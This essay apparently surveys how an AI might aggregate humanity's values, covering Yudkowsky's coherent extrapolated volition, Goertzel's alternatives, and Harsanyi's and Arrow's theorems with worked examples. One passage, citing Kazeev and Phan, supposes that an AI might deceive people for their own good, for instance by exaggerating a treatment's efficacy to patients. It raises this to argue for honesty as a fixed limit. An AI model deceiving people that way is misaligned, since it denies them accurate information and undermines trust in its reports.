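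The asymmetry makes sense if the predictions are unreliable, since a mistaken veto usually rules out one option while a mistaken command can rule out all the others. But it relies on a way of measuring how narrow a range of futures is, which Yudkowsky doesn't give. A ban on slavery seems to rule out a small share of futures if one counts every conceivable society, but a large share if one goes by the historical record.

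Where people's wishes depend on decisions they haven't made yet, the AI keeps their options open. If spread and muddle are too great overall, it leaves the problem pending rather than guessing, and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way.

### Why Yudkowsky demoted these rules

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the coherence rules while writing the paper. He realised he had been designing for two purposes at once. One was a lasting arrangement for people to live under, which he calls a "Nice Place to Live". The other was an "initial dynamic", a first process for finding out what process people would want to replace it.

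A strong "no" suits the lasting arrangement, but in a first process it creates inertia. If the programmers' version is flawed and replacing it takes near-unanimous agreement, the flaws will probably stay. A rule requiring compromise is also hard to abolish, because people would have to compromise on how to abolish it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite the whole process. He kept the coherence rules as "auxiliary dynamics", optional features that belong in the first process only if they don't obstruct such rewriting. He also had general reasons for leaving these features out at the start, since they add complexity, are guesses, and may be hard to remove later. He accepts that different first versions might still lead to different final ones.

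He gives a similar reason for not granting each person her own wish. A collective process could decide to hand control to individuals, but if everyone's wishes operate separately from the start, nobody can redesign the rules for how they affect each other, and the programmers must get those rules right at the first attempt. A six-month-old also has no aim of growing into an ordinary adult, so extrapolating an infant's wishes in isolation might produce a result that would horrify its parents.

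The demotion weakens the protection of minorities at the stage when people choose the later rules. Suppose that 80% of people would be thoroughly selfish even after reflection. They might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the 80% would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the other 20% from the next round. Under the original rules, strong opposition from the 20% might have blocked both. Yudkowsky says this outcome is a real possibility, and his safeguards against it lie outside the aggregation rule. The programmers may switch the AI off but not steer it. They may also appoint a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no.

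A later proposal on Arbital uses a more elaborate check. The AI extrapolates whether the project's contributors would accept the result for humanity as a whole. If they would reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, this time leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would disregard others if it had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This restores a strong "no", but only for the contributors.

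### Paperclips and pizza toppings

In Arbital's deliberately extreme example, nearly everyone would, after reflection, want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would still disagree about the best pizza topping. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of topping.

Suppose the options are a world of paperclips and three worlds that differ only in whether everyone's pizza has mushrooms, onions or pineapple. These four options make six pairs. Everyone agrees on the three pairs that include paperclips, but the overlap leaves the other three undecided. Counting pairs this way, half the content is lost, and adding toppings makes the loss look worse. With ten toppings, the overlap settles only 10 of 55 pairs.

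The result is very different if we count strength of preference. Suppose someone assigns 0 to the paperclips and 98, 99 and 100 to the three toppings. If the group assigns 0 to the paperclips and the same high number to every topping, the correlation between her utilities and the group's is above 0.999, so the overlap keeps almost everything she cares about.

Pizza is also an easy case because people can each choose their own. But Ann and Ben's canteen has to serve them both the same menu. If the AI stays out of their dispute, the canteen keeps serving meat, as Ben wants. Restraint by the AI favours people who are content with how things are or strong enough to change them.

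The Arbital entry describes a way to try to limit this problem by giving weight to strong minority wishes. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with very advanced technology, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. The entry's model is a parliament in which each group can use its limited influence on what matters most to it. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky warns that such a parliament could give enormous power to people who want to harm others if its fallback is a randomly chosen dictator.

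### The price of unanimity

The simplest version of "act where people agree" would require everyone to agree. Suppose 100 people consider a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 95% chance of taking the common view. The chance that all of them take it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For eight billion people to have an even chance of unanimity, each person's chance of dissenting would have to be about one in 11.5 billion.

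Setting the agreement threshold below 100% recovers most of this content. The table uses the rank correlation from earlier, but with yes-or-no questions instead of pairs of options. The correlation is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, divided by the total number of questions.

| Agreement required | Questions decided | Average correlation with each person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0.6% | 0.006 |
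| 95 of 100 | 62% | 0.57 |
| 90 of 100 | 99% | 0.89 |

The two measures are the same in the top row because a unanimous answer never goes against anyone. In the lower rows, the group sometimes overrules people, but it decides so many more questions that the average person is far better represented.

The averages are based on different people dissenting each time. Suppose instead that the same five people dissent on every question. With a threshold of 95, the group would decide every question against them, and their correlation with the group would be −1. Requiring unanimity would protect them, but the group would then decide nothing. Or suppose that all 100 people agree on nine questions in ten and split evenly on the tenth. The group could then decide 90% of the questions unanimously. Agreement averages 95% in all three cases, so we can't tell from average agreement how much a group can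 decide.

Setting the threshold requires a further choice. Agreement among 95 people isn't different in kind from agreement among 94, yet the choice between them could decide many questions. Thresholds can also produce cycles in the group's preferences even if no individual's ranking contains one, which strict unanimity can't. Suppose ten equal groups of people rank ten options. The first group ranks them from 1 to 10, the second ranks them from 2 to 10 and puts 1 last, and each later group likewise moves the previous group's top option to the bottom. Then 90% prefer option 1 to option 2, 90% prefer 2 to 3, and so on, but 90% also prefer option 10 to option 1. A group that acts on 90% agreement would be in the same position as the woman with the holiday tickets.

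Weighting by intensity can protect the five permanent dissenters on the questions that matter most to them. If they care about a question 20 times as much as the others do, their combined weight of 100 exceeds the majority's 95. But "20 times as much" presupposes a common scale for different people's utilities. Utilities don't come with one, as Ann and Ben's museum scores showed, so someone has to choose a normalisation. A rule that only counts how many people are on each side doesn't need this choice, but it gives mild and desperate preferences the same weight.

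### Combining the values people already have

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to drop the extrapolation. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), he retells the story of Fred and Steve, replacing the murder with a marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie, whom he finds clever and attractive. He also believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and hopes to become a being who feels no lust. Unconsciously, he is drawn to Susie because she reminds him of his mother, and if that attraction faded, the match would disgust him. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, marrying Susie isn't part of Fred's volition. Goertzel says he would be extremely wary of any being that told him such things about himself and then acted on them. He uses "volition" in its ordinary sense of what a person chooses, so Fred's volition is both to kill Steve and to marry Susie.

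Coherent aggregated volition starts from people's present goals and beliefs. Goertzel treats the two together because a goal's meaning usually depends on the person's beliefs, and he allows each person's set of goals and beliefs to contain contradictions. An algorithm then searches for a single set that is logically consistent, compact, similar on average to people's own sets, and well supported by evidence. The method can therefore give an answer even where people disagree, though possibly nobody holds the resulting set.

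Goertzel acknowledges that the method has many free parameters. One is the kind of average. Suppose three people place a policy on a scale from 0 to 1, with two of them at 0 and one at 1. The point with the smallest average distance from them is 0. The point with the smallest average squared distance is 1/3, and as the power increases further, the point approaches 1/2. The dissenter has no effect on the first result, but as the result approaches 1/2 she comes to count as much as the other two combined. The person running the algorithm must also decide how to measure evidence and compactness and how to trade the criteria against each other. Goertzel considers this freedom an advantage, since thoughtful people could produce a range of results and argue about them. He also suspects that CEV would have just as many parameters if someone specified it as precisely. This seems right, since CEV leaves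 k unspecified and lacks a measure of narrowness.

The main drawback is that the method includes people's worst wishes. In a LessWrong discussion, *A review of proposals toward safe AI*, one commenter objects that it would destroy the world because it includes, unmodified, wishes for the death of outsiders. This objection is too quick. The algorithm searches for something close to the average, so a hatred that few people share would have little effect. A hatred that most people share is more worrying, though the evidence criterion might remove it if it rests on false beliefs. Goertzel also suggests sampling people's goals only when they are in a reflective frame of mind, which would exclude rage but not settled malice. He concedes that his method would probably keep more of humanity's bad aspects than CEV, but he thinks it would let people outgrow their illusions for themselves, which he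 considers part of being human.

He also raises a more technical worry about extrapolation. In experiments with PLN, a probabilistic reasoning system, he started from inconsistent beliefs and repeatedly replaced one belief with another that fitted the rest better. Sometimes the result was very different from the original set, even though a consistent set existed fairly close to the original.

Such a case is easy to construct. Suppose a woman has ten beliefs in a row, and any two neighbours conflict unless she accepts both or rejects both. She accepts the first and rejects the other nine, so giving up the first would remove the only conflict. But suppose she starts by repairing the second, and each belief is tied more closely to the one before it than to the one after. She accepts the second to match the first. The second now conflicts with the third, so she accepts the third, and so on down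 the row. Each repair replaces a conflict with a milder one, and she ends up reversing nine beliefs instead of one.

The reflective trajectories described earlier could go wrong in this way if each step of R fixes one conflict at a time. Goertzel grants that his experiments aren't quite the same as CEV, and he gives no figures. Ending far from the start can also be an improvement, as when someone gives up nine prejudices after hearing good arguments. Goertzel's result still shows that consistent final values are poor evidence that the process that led to them was good. The distance label can't fully correct for this, because each small step may be easy to explain.

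Goertzel revised the proposal in 2012. As LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* explains, readers had confused aggregating with averaging. In the new version, people work out a "conceptual blend" together, a new view that combines important parts of their old ones. Each person must agree that the blend contains enough of their own view. This is close to the test of endorsement, and it gives everyone a veto. If 100 people each independently had a 95% chance of accepting a blend, the chance of all 100 accepting it would again be about 0.006. They would have to keep revising the blend in response to one another's objections.

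### If very little overlaps

The same LessWrong entry contains the objection that CEV assumes, without a strong basis, that people's extrapolated values will become coherent. Strictly speaking, Yudkowsky doesn't assume this. He accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, in which case the AI should stop. But an AI that always stopped would be useless, so he also gives reasons to expect some overlap.

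He expects reflection to correct people's errors and weaken impulses they would rather not have. He also argues that goodwill adds up while hatred cancels out. If two peoples hate each other, their wishes oppose each other, whereas the wishes of people who want everyone to do well reinforce each other. But hatred cancels out only when it is mutual and roughly equal. If most people hate the same small minority, their hatred adds up just as goodwill does.

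Yudkowsky also points out that an AI may be able to predict a population better than it can predict any one member. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal, without knowing which people. Predicting the population helps with spread, because uncertainty about individuals partly averages out, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement with the roughly one-fifth who would reject the proposal.

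Arbital replies that a complete lack of overlap would be suspicious. If a procedure found no sense in which many people would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, the most likely explanation is that someone had defined extrapolation badly. In that case, Yudkowsky would let the AI try a few alternatives, varying how far it extrapolates and choosing between two orders of evaluation, as long as it never forces an answer. But agreement means less when it comes from repeated attempts to find it. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

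Some overlap probably exists, then, and it may be enough for what Yudkowsky calls "emergency first aid", such as preventing extinction, but it probably does not extend much further. The commenter who disputed equal weights also notes that abundance could satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people have preferences about the world at large, and satisfying any one of these uses resources that others would want for something else.

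Arbital's account of helping a group goes beyond acting where values overlap. In its example, if you can bring only one kind of juice to two people, you should bring one they both like. If there isn't one, you should find a juice that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and perhaps flip a coin to decide who gets her way. The first step relies on agreement, but the coin flip shares out wins between people who disagree, so it needs a different justification.

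### If what people would want is the wrong standard

Even complete agreement might not satisfy someone who thinks that certain acts are wrong whatever anyone would want. One of Yudkowsky's early readers was uneasy that CEV made basic rights subject to a majority of extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn of an inalienable right only from the people who believe in it. He said that programmers who wrote a bill of rights into the AI would be imposing their own views on humanity, and that if he drew up ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. This is a good reason for programmers to be cautious, but it doesn't show that a right would cease to exist if most people, on reflection, didn't want it.

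Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what AI systems should be trained to do, propose requirements that no one's wishes can override. They want AI to aim at competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They agree with Yudkowsky that present preferences are a poor target but complain that CEV is "volitional all the way down", since what people would want remains the only test of correctness. They say CEV already requires accuracy and competence, because extrapolating what people would want if they knew more takes both. But it does not guarantee honesty or lawfulness. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity would approve of some well-meant deception.

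Kazeev and Phan give a medical example of kindly deception. Patients may stick to a treatment more reliably if someone exaggerates how well it works, so an AI that cared only about outcomes would learn to exaggerate. They therefore hold that honesty must be a limit on what the AI may do, because a good enough outcome could outweigh honesty if it were only one value among others.

Much of their evidence bears more on present values than on extrapolated ones. They cite UNICEF's estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. This is a serious problem for coherent aggregated volition but less of one for CEV, since many of these adults might change their minds if they fully understood the harm.

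The case for the floor itself is that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help almost any set of goals succeed. Kazeev and Phan compare them to Rawls's primary goods, which people need whatever else they want. But if honesty matters because it serves people's goals, it is unclear why an AI should be honest when a lie would serve everyone's considered goals better. One answer is that an AI allowed to judge each case would find too many exceptions, and that people couldn't easily catch its mistakes. This supports a strict rule while nobody can verify the AI's judgment, but idealised wishes could still be the right standard in the end.

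Kazeev and Phan also describe the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to deal with. That sounds like an appeal to idealised wishes. If the floor's authority comes from those wishes, it can't also override them without further argument.

One objection to the floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness is that it is a Western, post-Enlightenment package. Its proponents admit that any defence of it comes from within some tradition, but reply that each part can be checked against an external benchmark: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the speaker believes, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably. People can check an AI against these benchmarks today, but nobody can check one against humanity's extrapolated wishes. Still, knowing how to detect lies doesn't settle whether honesty should take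 priority over everything else people want.

Above the floor, they leave most disagreements to pluralism. An AI advising individuals can adapt to each person's values. But one of their examples of a legitimate disagreement is economic growth against conservation, and people who share an environment have to make that choice together.

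## Adding up extrapolated utilities

If Ann and Ben share an environment and disagree about growth and conservation, a rule that acts only on agreement can't settle their disagreement. Adding up their utilities would give an answer. This method puts each person's extrapolated utility function on a common scale, adds the numbers for each outcome, and ranks the outcomes by their totals, so it compares every pair of options. But a common scale is hard to find, and a total over many people may reflect little of any one person's values.

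### What a ranking leaves out

A group could use only each person's order of preference instead of utilities. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, for a finite group with three or more options, the only rules that meet four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always become the group's. The rule must work for any combination of individual rankings. It must always return a complete group ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers x to y, the group must too. And the group's ranking of x and y must depend only on how people rank those two. Majority voting on each pair fails because it can produce cycles, as the ten groups with ten options showed.

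Rankings also don't show how much people care. Ann might give up a great deal to get meat out of the canteen while Ben barely minds, but their rankings would be just as opposed if Ben cared a great deal and Ann barely minded. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, calls a utility function ordinal if only the order of its values is meaningful, and cardinal if the sizes of the differences between them are meaningful too. Utilities based on choices between gambles, like Ann's museum scores, are cardinal.

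Measured strengths of preference can avoid Arrow's result, but only if they are comparable between people. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility still holds when each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Adding utilities requires a common unit but not a common zero, because moving Ann's zero changes every option's total by the same amount.

### Harsanyi's theorem

By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists had given up on the idea of welfare as a sum of comparable utilities. John Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, opens by conceding that the idea had not withstood criticism. Abram Bergson had recommended replacing it with a "social welfare function", whose mathematical form each person could choose according to their own ethical judgments. Harsanyi proved that people have much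 less freedom in choosing the form.

In the version that Coulhon and Mongin (1989) state, the theorem has three premises:

1. Each individual's preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so a utility function represents them.
2. The group's preferences satisfy the same conditions.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

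U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_N u_N + b.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains why with an example about sharing out fruit. Ann's utility runs from 0 for her worst fruit to 1 for her best, and Ben's is scaled the same way. U(a, b) is the group's utility when Ann gets a fruit worth a to her and Ben gets one worth b to him, with U(0, 0) = 0.

Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann her a and Ben his b, and tails gives both of them their worst fruit. In the second, heads gives Ann her a and Ben his worst, and tails gives Ben his b and Ann her worst. Ann has an even chance of a in both, so she is indifferent between them, and so is Ben. By the third premise the group is indifferent too. Its expected utilities must therefore be equal:

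½U(a, b) + ½U(0, 0) = ½U(a, 0) + ½U(0, b),

which gives U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b).

For Ann, a fruit worth a is by definition as good as a lottery that gives her best fruit with probability a and her worst otherwise. If Ben gets his worst fruit either way, the group must also treat these as equally good, so U(a, 0) = a × U(1, 0). The same reasoning for Ben gives U(0, b) = b × U(0, 1). Writing w for U(1, 0) and v for U(0, 1), we get U(a, b) = wa + vb. This sketch assumes that one can change Ann's fruit without affecting Ben, but the full theorem doesn't need that assumption.

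The three premises allow a group to maximise Ann's utility minus Ben's. To rule out such a group, we need a stronger version of the third premise, on which the group must prefer one gamble to another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Then every weight can be positive.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, applies the result to an AI that acts on everyone's values. If the AI is consistent about risk but doesn't maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, it may choose something that every person thinks is worse than the alternative. Suppose an AI adds a bonus for equality when it compares outcomes. It can give Ann and Ben 4 units of utility each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Both would prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 5 units, but if the bonus is large enough, the AI chooses the equal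 split. The post argues that individual utilities already account for the usual reasons to favour equality, because people are averse to risk and an extra pound matters more to someone who has few.

The second premise is the most doubtful one when fairness matters. Suppose Ann and Ben equally want one indivisible prize. The summed utility is the same whether Ann gets it outright or they toss a coin for it, though many people would say the toss is better. A commenter under the post gives a harder case. One agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants 90% of it turned into staples, and each would have a 30% chance of winning a fight. An AI that leaves neither of them worse off than fighting has to prefer an even lottery to certain paperclips and also to certain staples. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences, because the value of a lottery lies between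 the values of its prizes. Another commenter suggests tossing the coin first and then building an AI for the winner. This is consistent, but the compromise then lies in the coin toss and not in the AI's goals. If Ann and Ben care how a decision is made, their utilities can include that, and so the sum will too. If they don't care, it is harder to say why the group should.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also discuss what John Broome calls the standard objection, that utilities derived from choices between gambles may not measure well-being, so a sum of them need not be a sum of well-being. This objection matters a lot for utilitarianism but less here, because the aim is to combine extrapolated values, which are about much more than the agent's own well-being.

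### The weights

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights. Doubling all of Ann's utilities and halving her weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until somebody fixes the units. The choice of weights can greatly affect the result. A common objection to adding utilities is that a "utility monster", who gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, would end up with everything. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, its author replies that we can multiply the monster's utilities by a small number. This solves the problem and is consistent with the theorem, but so is multiplying Ben's utilities by a small number.

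Two natural ways of fixing the units can lead to different choices. Suppose Ann and Ben give four options these utilities:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One method gives everyone the same range, so each person's best option is one unit above their worst. Ann's and Ben's numbers already satisfy this. The other method gives everyone the same variance, a measure of how widely the numbers spread around their average. Ann's standard deviation, the square root of her variance, is about 0.43, because three of her four options are close together near the bottom of her scale. Ben's is 0.5. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation therefore stretches Ann's scale more than Ben's.

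| Common scale | Total for A | Total for B | Choice | Correlation with Ann | Correlation with Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 1.00 | 1.05 | B | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Equal variances | 2.35 | 2.12 | A | 0.47 | 0.47 |

A wins whenever a unit of Ben's original scale gets less than 0.95 times the weight of a unit of Ann's. Equalising the ranges makes this weight ratio 1, and equalising the variances makes it about 0.85.

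Equal variances look fairer when judged by correlation, since with two people the total always correlates equally with both people's utilities. But the method is sensitive to how one lists the options. If A, Ann's favourite, appears twice, perhaps because someone describes two trivially different versions of it, Ann's standard deviation rises to 0.48 and Ben's falls slightly to 0.49. The totals become 2.07 for A and 2.14 for B, so B wins instead of A.

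When everyone's utilities are scaled to the same range, duplicating an option doesn't change the result, but adding an extreme option can. Suppose we add an option E that Ann rates at 0 and Ben at −1. Nobody would choose E, but it doubles Ben's range, so each of his original units counts for half as much, and A now beats B by 1.5 to 1.05. This violates Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on a third. A person also loses influence if she can imagine something much worse than the other options, and the method can't handle someone whose utilities have no upper or lower limit.

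There are principled arguments for particular scales. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) mentions a 2021 theorem by Brandl that leads to a sum of utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Such a theorem is useful because people who disagree about the scale can debate its premises instead, though someone who dislikes the effect of option E will want to know which premise produced it.

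Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, also require that if two separate groups each prefer x to y, the two groups together prefer x to y. Under some technical conditions, each person must then have the same weight in every group she joins, so Ann's weight can't be reset each time someone new arrives. The requirement doesn't determine what her weight is, and a weaker form of it allows a strict ranking, in which the group ignores Ann whenever someone ranked above her is present.

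### Whether reflection could settle the scale

In one sense, more reflection can't reveal the right scale for extrapolated utilities. More information may change Ann's utility function, but its unit is still arbitrary at the limit of reflection, so comparing it with Ben's requires some further fact.

Harsanyi thinks that psychology gives us a basis for comparing different people's utilities. His example is a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, which he would want to give to the friend who would enjoy it most. He thinks that psychological laws, the same for everyone, determine how much a friend would enjoy it, given the concert and the friend's upbringing, experience and so on. If we knew those laws, we could work out who should get the ticket. He admits that we know very little about them and will often get comparisons wrong, particularly between people from very different backgrounds, but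 a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. If he is right, idealisation would help a great deal, because a fully informed agent would know the laws.

Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* takes a more definite unit from the economist Francis Edgeworth: the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. If this increase counts the same for everyone, their utilities can be measured on a common scale. Someone who notices finer differences will then have more units between misery and bliss, and so more influence.

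Both proposals work best for enjoyment. Suppose Ann's extrapolated values include the survival of a forest after her death, and Ben's include keeping a promise to someone who will never find out. Neither of them wants a feeling, and there may be no psychological quantity by which to compare their concerns. Harsanyi accepts that comparisons may become impossible in hard cases, such as judging how much satisfaction others get from an esoteric art form that one does not enjoy. He thinks such cases rarely matter for moral or political decisions. They would matter more often for extrapolated values, which may differ greatly from concerns about ordinary pleasures and calamities.

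We could also ask the idealised people which scale they would endorse. If they all agree on one, that is a good reason to use it. If Ann favours equal variances and Ben favours equal ranges, we have to aggregate their opinions about scales, and weighing those opinions by strength would require another scale. Bargaining could also produce weights, based on what each of them could get without the other, but those weights would partly reflect each person's power.

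### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's gambles have known probabilities that everyone accepts. People usually disagree about probabilities as well as values, which causes problems for adding up their utilities.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to a duel that only the winner will survive. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing. Each also believes he has an 85% chance of winning, so his expected utility from the duel is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, and both prefer to fight. But if we add their utilities on these scales, the total is −4 whoever wins, against 0 for no duel. The total is therefore higher without the duel, whatever probabilities the group uses.

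This is an instance of a general conflict. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, assume that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief all its members share and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. They prove that the group must then take its beliefs from a single member. Philippe Mongin proved a related result in 1995 for a group that must satisfy the same conditions of rational choice as its members. If the group follows unanimous strict preferences, one person must dictate either its beliefs or its values. If it must also follow unanimous indifference, and prefer any option that someone prefers and nobody opposes, then in general no rule meets all the conditions.

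Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, faults the requirement to follow unanimous preferences. He calls unanimity spurious when people want the same thing for conflicting reasons. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group wants it because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. Everyone else loves that way of life and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge.

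Such cases are easy to produce. Suppose Ann wants the canteen to stop serving meat and Ben wants it to continue. If Ann thinks a team will probably win on Saturday and Ben thinks it will probably lose, both may be happy to stop serving meat if it wins and keep serving it if it loses. They agree on the bet only because they disagree about both the match and the menu. Mongin shows that, under standard assumptions, any two people whose probabilities differ at all and who rank some pair of outcomes oppositely will agree spuriously on infinitely many choices. He stresses that he means ideally reflective people who can defend their preferences. Acting where extrapolated wishes coincide therefore has the same weakness, since people's wishes about the bridge would be counted as perfectly coherent.

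Gilboa and his co-authors propose that unanimity should bind the group only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of all the outcomes involved, which isn't true of the duel. They add that this doesn't show that the duel shouldn't take place, only that the men's agreement can't justify it. With this restriction the impossibility disappears, and the group's utility function and probabilities must each be a weighted sum of its members'. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a different restriction, on the ground that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. Unanimity counts if some single belief would justify each person's preference. No such belief justifies the duel, because it would have to give each man more than a five-in-six chance of winning.

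### What full information would change

Idealisation solves this problem if it gives people full information, because their beliefs then agree. If the gentlemen knew who would win, one of them would apologise. But idealisation that gives people only some of the missing information may not make their beliefs agree.

Sometimes sharing information is enough. In an example from Mongin's paper, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which very few balls are white, say one in a hundred, and put it back. Each sees only their own ball. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is very unlikely to be even. Only someone who drew white would say this, because the other ball is probably not white, which would make the total one. Someone who drew another colour would expect a total of zero, which is even. An observer can therefore infer that both drew white and that the total is certainly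 even, yet averaging the two people's probabilities would give an even total only 1%. If the two people heard each other's answers, they would reach the observer's conclusion themselves.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), the published version of Pivato and Tchouante's paper, raises a similar problem for the restriction that Gilboa and his co-authors propose. People may agree on the probabilities and on what to do, even though each has private information that would change everyone's mind if they pooled it. The restricted rule would still make the group do what they agreed on.

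Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge, then their current probabilities must be the same. Without a shared prior, they can still disagree. Suppose Ann starts at even odds on some claim and Ben at 100 to 1 against. They see the same evidence, which is ten times as likely if the claim is true. Ann is now at 10 to 1 in favour and Ben at 10 to 1 against, though neither has private information left to share or has made an error in updating. More evidence would eventually bring them together, but there may be little more to find about a unique event, such as what happens to a society that nobody has tried to build. For this reason, one commenter on the LessWrong post doubts that an AI could simply ask what everyone would want if they knew the probabilities as well as it did. Whether that question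 has one answer may depend on what priors are and whether people share them.

If differences remain, the group needs a way to combine beliefs. If it averages them, the result depends on whether it does so before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose Ann thinks a claim is 50% likely, Ben thinks it is 10% likely, and they then receive evidence that is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If they average first and then update, they get about 79%. If they update first, to 90% and 50%, and then average, they get 70%. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group can avoid this by combining values with a weighted sum and beliefs with a weighted geometric mean. For a single yes-or-no claim with equal weights, this means taking the square root of the product of their odds, which gives 75% here in either order.

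Pivato and Tchouante see no reason for one theorem to determine both a group's utility function and its beliefs, since the first is an ethical question and the second is a question about evidence. Their condition on unanimous preferences yields a weighted sum of people's utilities and doesn't constrain the group's beliefs. An AI could then add up people's utilities and use the best probabilities it has. This seems sensible as long as people's values can be separated from their beliefs. Goertzel doubted that they could, because the meaning of a goal usually depends on the person's beliefs. If Ann wants to do God's will, for example, it isn't obvious what her utilities would be once the AI has replaced her belief that God exists with its own view.

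### Values without a common measure

All these results assume that each person has a complete utility function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, deny that people generally do. They argue that some values may be incommensurable, so that a person has no fixed rate at which she trades one for another. They also argue that rational agents need not satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory.

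Suppose a woman can become a surgeon or a cellist and finds neither life better than the other. If the two had equal utility for her, a slightly higher salary for the surgeon would make her prefer surgery. But it may well not, and then no pair of utilities describes her, because unequal ones would mean that she already preferred one career. She might find a way to weigh the two careers against each other if she reflected for longer, but an idealisation procedure that forced her to find one would be adding content to her values.

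One way to respect such gaps is to represent a person by a set of utility functions, and to rank x above y only where all of them do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention partial orders and utilities with several components as similar alternatives. We can treat the weights the same way. If we can't say whether a unit of Ben's scale should count for half as much as a unit of Ann's or twice as much, we can keep every ratio in between. In the example with four options, A, B and C rank above D, and B ranks above C, whichever of these ratios we use. The order of A and B, and of A and C, depends on the ratio. Without a fixed scale, the group therefore decides only four of the six pairs, and is back to acting on agreement, since these are exactly the pairs on which nobody objects.

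Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion. They would align many systems with norms that the people concerned agree on for each role, rather than align one powerful system with everyone's combined preferences. Much of their evidence is about people's current preferences, which shift with context and which people partly construct when asked. Idealised values might be steadier, but the argument from incomparable values applies to them too, because it doesn't depend on people being confused.

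### What happens to one person in a large sum

Suppose everyone has a utility function and we have agreed to scale these functions to equal variance. We can still ask how closely their total matches each person's function.

Write each person's utilities over a long list of options as a vector, a row of numbers with one entry per option. Subtract the person's average from every entry and rescale so that the vector has length 1. The correlation between two people is then the inner product of their vectors, which one gets by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose each vector has a part that everyone shares and a part of its own:

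uᵢ = √s · c + √(1 − s) · eᵢ.

Here c is the shared direction and eᵢ is the individual one. Both have length 1, so s is the squared length of the shared part. We assume that the individual directions have zero inner product with c and with one another, which is nearly true if they are random and the list of options is long. The correlation between any two people is then s.

Now average N people. The shared parts add up in full, while the individual parts point in different directions and mostly cancel. The average is √s · c plus √(1 − s)/N times the sum of the eᵢ, and its squared length is

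L² = s + (1 − s)/N.

The inner product of the average with any one person's vector is also s + (1 − s)/N. To get the correlation, we divide this by the length of the average, L, which leaves L itself:

correlation = √(s + (1 − s)/N).

| People | s = 0 | s = 0.04 | s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

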